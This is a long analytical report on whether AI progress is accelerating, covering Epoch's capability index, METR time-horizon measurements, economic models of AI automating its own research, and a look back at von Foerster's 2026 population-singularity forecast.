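Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% range 5 to 14 months). At that rate, each unit of computing becomes 2.8 times as effective every year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this increases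 effective training compute about 14-fold a year (range 9 to 27).

Some of this gain may also depend on spending. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency over the period. They removed innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. With estimates from other research added, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement. Larger experiments suggested that most of the unexplained gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks increases with the amount of computing.

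A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer who stopped building larger systems would probably see efficiency improve more slowly too. It is therefore risky to forecast better methods and larger budgets as independent trends.

### A change of pace in 2024

Training compute measures effort, so a forecaster also needs to measure what the trained systems can do. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. Its statistical method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

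Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. Epoch calls this an acceleration of about 90%, but the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines did better than one line in 80% or 90% of cases, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra parameters. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

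Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the April date is earlier than the first of these, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Epoch later used data up to September 2026 to fit separate lines for reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6, and the reasoning line started nearly five points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross around February 2024. The April date is probably an artefact of requiring the lines to join, because a fit that allows no jump has to start bending before the jump happened.

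A jump followed by a steeper line looks more like a switch between Hanson's growth modes than the continuous acceleration Kurzweil described in 2001. It would be a very small switch, though, since the slope only roughly doubled.

### One step or continuing acceleration

If AI progress sped up in 2024, forecasts depend on whether that was a single change of slope or part of a continuous acceleration. After a single change, the index should keep rising by about 14 points a year, whereas under continuous acceleration the yearly gain should keep growing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous, which a search for a single breakpoint can miss.

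Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves predicted progress on four measures of AI ability. The curves included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

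Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, a combined mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate. A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

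Later scores give a rough test of continuous acceleration. The slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year describe periods centred on early 2023 and early 2025. If the slope had kept rising at a steady rate, it would have been about 19 points a year by early 2026. The best public score actually rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, almost exactly the same rate as in the eleven months before GPT-5. This is only weak evidence for a single increase in the slope rather than continuous acceleration, because the two predictions differ by about three points over the ten months after GPT-5, roughly the uncertainty in Fable 5's score.

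Companies also have unreleased systems, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included several of Anthropic's in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

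In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the newer internal models rule out the explanation that AI progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could see it that way.

Part of the speed-up may still be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. In Epoch's public data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to June 2026, a 1.7-fold speed-up even without any internal models. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind GPT-5 and ended it in first place, so it improved faster than the frontier did. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The report is a serious reason to doubt that the 2024 slope still holds, but it covers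 one company and only about a year of faster growth.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR gives the systems a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

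METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228. The doubling time depends heavily on which tasks are used and on the starting date.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the new figure in the first row uses their old scores. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. A forecaster who switched from the first to the second would expect AI to complete month-long tasks years earlier.

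Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look faster, though the models were the same. It lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and used estimated times for the rest. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

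A pace of about four months per doubling is better supported than the 89-day figure. In the January table, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It therefore doubled every 113 days, or every 130 days if the 320-minute figure is 20% too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives roughly four months.

By then, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out this interval in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

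METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. This weakens the suspicion that the earlier trend was only an effect of a test running out of hard tasks.

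The faster pace could still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. The post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the total. Epoch's index had not slowed by June 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on an exact date.

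### What the vertical axis can hide

Unlike computing per dollar, ability has no natural unit. As with chess ratings, the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. It can also seem to slow down. *General capability*, an essay on this problem, gives an example in which two equal steps in ability raise someone's chance of outscoring another person on a maths test from 50% to 73%, and then to only 88%.

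METR's scale has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises fairly steadily with each further doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through much of the easy stretch during 2024, which probably made progress that year look faster than it was. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond that stretch, so it doesn't explain the later doubling time of about four months.

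Some findings do not depend on the choice of scale. If a trend's slope suddenly doubles, it will also double on any other scale that varies smoothly around that point. But stretching the upper part of a scale can create a gradual acceleration, and compressing it can remove one. Reasoning models also outscored other models released at about the same time, and no change of scale can reverse that order. The evidence for a change in late 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular long-run curve. Forecasters who extend the index to a mathematical singularity are relying on the part of the data that is most sensitive to the choice of scale.

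### Tasks that computers can't mark

The faster progress may also apply to only some kinds of work. Epoch found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to use. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

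OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on its own researchers' work rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents were thus more successful at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March. At success rates in this range, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with a doubling time of four months.

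However, the time horizon for OpenAI's real work is much shorter than METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, eight months after METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He finds that at 80% reliability, the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

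These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that test scores are a poor guide to how soon AI will change most work. They are weaker evidence that AI progress is slow, because OpenAI's agents improved a great deal in seven months.

### How often technologies leave their trends

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power per kilogram, and the George Washington Bridge, for suspension bridge length. Large jumps do happen, but because AI Impacts looked for likely examples, its list can't show how often an ordinary technology has one.

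AI Impacts generally looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and by this standard the arrival of reasoning models was a small event. Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year. The first reasoning model on the frontier, o1-mini, scored four points above it, which is about eight months of progress. Three months later, OpenAI's o1 was about sixteen months ahead of the line. By June 2026, the frontier was nearly three years ahead, mostly because its scores had been rising faster than the line. Ten years is a demanding threshold for an index whose earlier trend covers only two years, but the result still gives little support to the view that AI progress will come in sudden leaps.

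Changes of slope seem to be more common. Nordhaus found one in computing around the Second World War, Sevilla and colleagues found one in training compute around 2010, and Epoch found one in AI ability in 2024. A forecaster who extends any of these trends for twenty years should expect its slope to change again. Growth sped up in all three cases, but it may slow down next time because training budgets can't keep growing at their recent rate.

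### What new data would show

Epoch's trend for public models reaches a score of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. If the public frontier rose from Fable 5's score at 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier pace, it would reach about 176 by then. A score above 176 would be good evidence that the 2024 slope no longer holds. A score near 170 would be consistent with a one-time jump, though it wouldn't rule out faster progress inside companies. Developers could help check for that by giving outside testers the scores and completion dates of their internal models, including models they decided not to release.

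METR could also make its time-horizon estimates more reliable by timing people on many more long tasks. If it kept a fixed set of tasks hidden for several years, changes in the test could not affect the trend. Results at 80% reliability on real work would show whether the gap that Naam describes is growing.

Spending figures would help show what drives the trend. If training budgets levelled off and Epoch's index still rose by 14 points a year, better methods would have to be making up for the lost growth in computing. If the index slowed soon after budgets did, the recent pace came mostly from increased spending, and forecasters should not extend it past the point where companies can afford to sustain it.

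## Can AI restore the feedback from output to ideas?

Greater output once fed more people, some of whom came up with new ideas that raised output further. AI could restore this feedback if money spent on computers buys research. Even then, growth would accelerate only if improvements in AI add to research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists have measured how much harder ideas are getting to find in many industries. The evidence on how much AI adds to research is newer, and most of it comes from the companies that develop AI.

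### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers would improve a technology by the same percentage every year. Across the industries, products and firms studied, productivity fell sharply while research effort rose substantially. Keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), on an early version of the study, puts the fall in chip researchers' productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

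Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". It argues that after 25 doublings, the next one takes chips from 32 million to 64 million times their original density, and there is no reason to expect the team that achieved the first doubling to manage that. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change what the finding means for forecasts. If a trend has held only because research effort kept growing, it will slow down when the effort stops growing.

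Progress can still accelerate when research productivity falls. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. If each doubling of density had also doubled research effort, progress would have accelerated rapidly. That didn't happen because denser chips don't design their successors, so companies had to hire more people to do it. AI systems might design their own successors.

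### The condition for acceleration

A standard equation for research describes both effects:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured so that doubling it lets the same computers do twice as much AI work. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort helps. It is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. If β is 0.5, doubling A lowers the growth rate by about 29%.

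Now suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research. Doubling A then doubles R, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The exponent λ − β is the feedback exponent B from the growth equation. Growth accelerates if B is above zero, or equivalently if λ/β is above one.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after A doubles once | 7% higher | 10% lower |
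| Growth rate after A doubles ten times | twice as high | about a third as high |
| Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes six months | about 3 months | about 15 months |

In the right-hand column, progress slows even though machines design better machines, as Good imagined. In the left-hand column, growth accelerates less abruptly than the word "explosion" suggests. The curve reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, but software has to improve a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles.

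Progress could also speed up a great deal without meeting the condition. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do ten times as much research. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate immediately rises fourfold. If β is 0.75, the rate then declines, but it doesn't return to its old level until software has improved 10,000-fold. A forecaster could easily mistake the first year of this for the start of runaway growth.

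### What the ratio might be

When progress is steady, extra effort offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the ratio for AI. It puts growth in training efficiency at threefold a year. It assumes that research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. This gives a ratio of one, which is on the boundary.

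Other measurements of software progress lead to quite different results. The table holds growth in research effort at threefold and varies only the efficiency estimate, using figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
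| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The range is too wide to show whether full automation would lead to acceleration. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower every ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing this unevenly, the method's assumption of steady progress no longer holds.

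All these ratios also count the computers used for experiments as part of research effort. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't necessarily give them more computers for their experiments.

### What could hold the loop back

The best-known account of bottlenecks is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It treats production as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheaper, those tasks take up less of total cost, and growth depends increasingly on the tasks that machines still do badly. This helps explain how two centuries of automation could coincide with fairly steady growth. In the paper's model, growth can become explosive if automation extends to all the tasks involved in producing ideas, but a few tasks that are hard to automate may be enough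 to prevent it.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI development. If training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%. The result is a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI starts improving the other process too. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double.

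Experiments may be the most important bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Making every researcher 12 times as productive would raise total research effort about 2.3-fold if researchers account for a third of research costs, computing accounts for the rest, and the two can partly replace each other. It would hardly help if each idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, but its results were inconclusive.

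Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their value. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which each software improvement raises ability only up to a limit set by the computing used for training. Once a system reaches that limit, better algorithms have no effect until the company uses more computing for training.

According to The Indian Express, METR found no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. This is the most direct observation so far, but thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A bottleneck may also have little effect until the work around it becomes several times faster.

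Some skills may be hard to acquire inside a data centre. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system gets good at solving problems only by encountering them, which for most problems means slow and expensive use in the real world. If so, AI's progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while its broader abilities improved much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

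Energy and materials set looser limits. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) compares ENIAC, a 1940s computer that used about 55 watts for each calculation per second, with a desktop that uses 75 watts for ten trillion calculations per second. Energy per calculation therefore halved roughly every 1.6 years. But the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If both trends continued for five years, computing would grow about 380-fold and its electricity use about 45-fold. Power companies would struggle to supply that much electricity, and neighbours may object to new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

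### From AI research to the whole economy

In a 2021 report on explosive growth, published by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson concluded that AI could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year this century, about ten times its recent rate. If machines can replace workers, output can buy more labour, and some of that labour produces ideas, as in Kremer's population loop.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in their 2023 paper *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also found explosive growth plausible if AI could do most human work. They examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they thought the open questions were too serious for anyone to be highly confident.

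Two of the proposed mechanisms don't require λ/β to be above one. Automating many jobs within a few years would raise output quickly, even if it happened only once. And if AI workers repay their cost within a year and their owners reinvest the returns, the workforce can double about every year without any technological progress. That growth would be exponential rather than hyperbolic, but far faster than any on record. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend less on the returns to research than forecasts of an intelligence explosion do, and more on whether AI can do physical and personal work and how quickly people can build what it needs.

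Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was already heading this way. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses switch to an input when it gets cheaper. If it is above one for computers and software, spending shifts towards them until they dominate production, and growth accelerates because computers help to produce more computers. If it is below one, computing takes a shrinking share of costs, and further progress in it eventually stops adding to growth.

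In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the number of workers stays fixed. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, but workers receive almost none of total income. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

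Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data ending around 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour substitute easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1; perhaps higher for information capital | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
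| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity surges in industries outside information technology, where poor measurement of computing would show up | No broad surge | Negative |

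He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which in his simulation begins when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share kept rising at its recent pace, it would pass 80% around 2100. Judged instead by information capital's share of all capital, the singularity would be more than a century away.

These dates are less informative than the tests. Nordhaus, who called such projections primitive, extended the two positive trends at a steady pace, but capital accumulates faster and faster in his model, so the wait would be shorter if the model is right. The negative results are strong evidence that cheap computing alone had not accelerated the economy by 2014. They are much weaker evidence about AI systems that do research, because those systems came later and because an acceleration inside a few companies would hardly affect national statistics at first. Productivity growth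 outside the technology industry is still a good place to look for signs that AI has started to transform the economy.

### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, sorted them into 378 categories, and had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of work. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

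The rise is probably real, since it is far too large for small rating errors to explain. But Anthropic chose the categories, and its own product rated them. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, which may differ greatly from how much of the progress AI causes. If the tasks that Claude leads took people no time and the rest took as long as before, staff could do only 35% more.

OpenAI's spending on coding agents has risen steeply too. A company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows its median researcher using almost none in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. Companies don't usually pay that much for something useless, although staff may use an expensive tool freely when their employer pays.

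Surveys of staff are harder to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in a risk report and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, wording and people's poor record at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid this problem by using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard model implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI systems may well write longer code than people do.

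Agents working alone have achieved less. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot gathers the low fruit quickly, but people still have to pick the rest. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each 1% gain took very roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record, and their contributions were small. The test was hard because contestants had already found most of the easy gains, but frontier research is hard for the same reason.

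### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use these observations to build a test that multiplies three numbers: the return to research (about 1), the gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the points gained when training efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (about 6.5). If the product is above one, progress accelerates without more staff or computing. Given the other two estimates, each point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

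Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Early in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff using another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, so the loops are probably weaker than this estimate implies.

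A second approach gives the same answer. It assumes that companies spend their money well, and so spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. With an older estimate of the extent to which better models can replace larger numbers of them, Cunningham and colleagues' formula puts the gain per point at 15% to 30% of the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. No company has published the figure, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

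Their calibration leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more computers. At 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the revenue loop would have to supply about 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. If companies put the extra money into training, revenue would have to rise roughly 7% for each point on the index. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the index has risen about 15 points a year, which is between 7% and 8% per point. The two loops together could therefore already be close to the threshold. This calculation is generous because it assumes that all revenue growth came from better models and that the staff estimated their own productivity correctly. Revenue also can't grow faster than the economy for long.

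METR's November assessment is newer than these estimates and put Anthropic's recent speed-up at about 1.9-fold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods and was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

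The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling is measured against the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, though thezvi says its report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's figures are too uncertain to settle this, since 1.7 and 2 are both well within their range.

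Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

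The pace can double even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. By the formula for chain reactions, a loop of strength 0.56 multiplies the effect of each outside improvement by about 2.3. The doubling doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because a single large rise in research effort would look much the same at first. Cotra notes that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

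The same assessment offers some evidence on whether the loop is getting stronger. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling meets the 15% threshold only if the model improved by less than about 4.5 points. Anthropic's models improve that much in a little over two months at METR's estimated pace, so if the staff's estimates are right, the latest productivity gain probably fell just short of the threshold. Those estimates came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system.

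Naam found a gap when he compared OpenAI's real research tasks with METR's chart. If the same gap exists at Anthropic, a point on the index now adds less to research than it seems to, and the loop is weaker than these calculations imply.

### What would settle it

Researchers could replace the staff polls with experiments. A company could randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each team improves a training method in a month. Repeating this with every new model would show whether the gain per index point is approaching 15%. The company could also vary how much computing each team gets, to find out whether computing is the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone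 would help almost as much as doubling both, computing is not yet holding research back.

Companies could also publish how much computing they have used to train each model since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Outsiders could then estimate λ/β with current data. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its speed. That report would be most useful if it included these numbers, which reveal little about how any particular method works.

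The clearest evidence would come from a period when a company's staff and computing power stopped growing. If its models still improved at an increasing rate for a year or more, on real research tasks as well as tests, the feedback loop would be sustaining itself. If progress slowed within a few months, the recent speed-up would have depended on growing budgets, with AI only multiplying their effect.

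## How forecasts made from these trends have turned out

Most forecasts that extend a long trend are about years still to come, but two sets are old enough to check. Von Foerster's date for infinite population was Friday, 13 November 2026. In the 1990s, Kurzweil made some 250 specific predictions about life in 2009 and 2019.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the choice of day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The formula behind the year, 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, also gives a population for every earlier year.

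| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times the actual figure |
| 2026 (January) | 206 | 8.3 | 25 times the actual figure |

Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) calls the first three decades of this record impressive. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says that the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall below its predictions around 1993. Until then, the formula had predicted too few people. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups published in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: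 Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

The 1987 title was correct about total population, but the growth rate had already fallen below the formula's. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years in which population reached each billion, which are enough to compare the two rates.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth required by the formula |
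|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 (3 to 4 billion) | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 (4 to 5 billion) | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 (5 to 6 billion) | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The formula's failure was visible in growth rates by the mid-1980s, but in total population only about ten years later, because population had been above the curve and took time to drop below it. Birth rates kept falling after that. Aktuálně.cz's *Dnešek označili za soudný den. Jejich výpočty desítky let překvapivě vycházely* (2026) reports United Nations figures of 3.31 children per woman in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024.

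### Why a good fit was a poor guide

The forecast by von Foerster and colleagues covered more population growth than the whole record it was based on. They thought their extrapolation was modest because they had almost two thousand years of data and were going only 4% beyond the last observation, which is about right if measured in years. But on their formula, population doubled 4.8 times between the time of Christ and 1958, and then had to double another 6.2 times by January 2026. Any hyperbolic curve has this problem near its end, since most of its growth takes place in the last few years.

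Basic biology could have ruled out the final years of the curve. By 2020 the formula required population to grow by 14% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people, so each would have needed to give birth roughly every twenty months. Growth therefore had to slow well before 2026, although this calculation doesn't show exactly when.

The published margin of error, five and a half years either way, is too small to explain the overestimate. Even if the formula's date is moved to 2032, the latest the margin allows, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number. The margin measures how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is right, and doesn't include the chance that the formula is wrong. Roodman's range of 16 years either side of 2047 has the same limitation.

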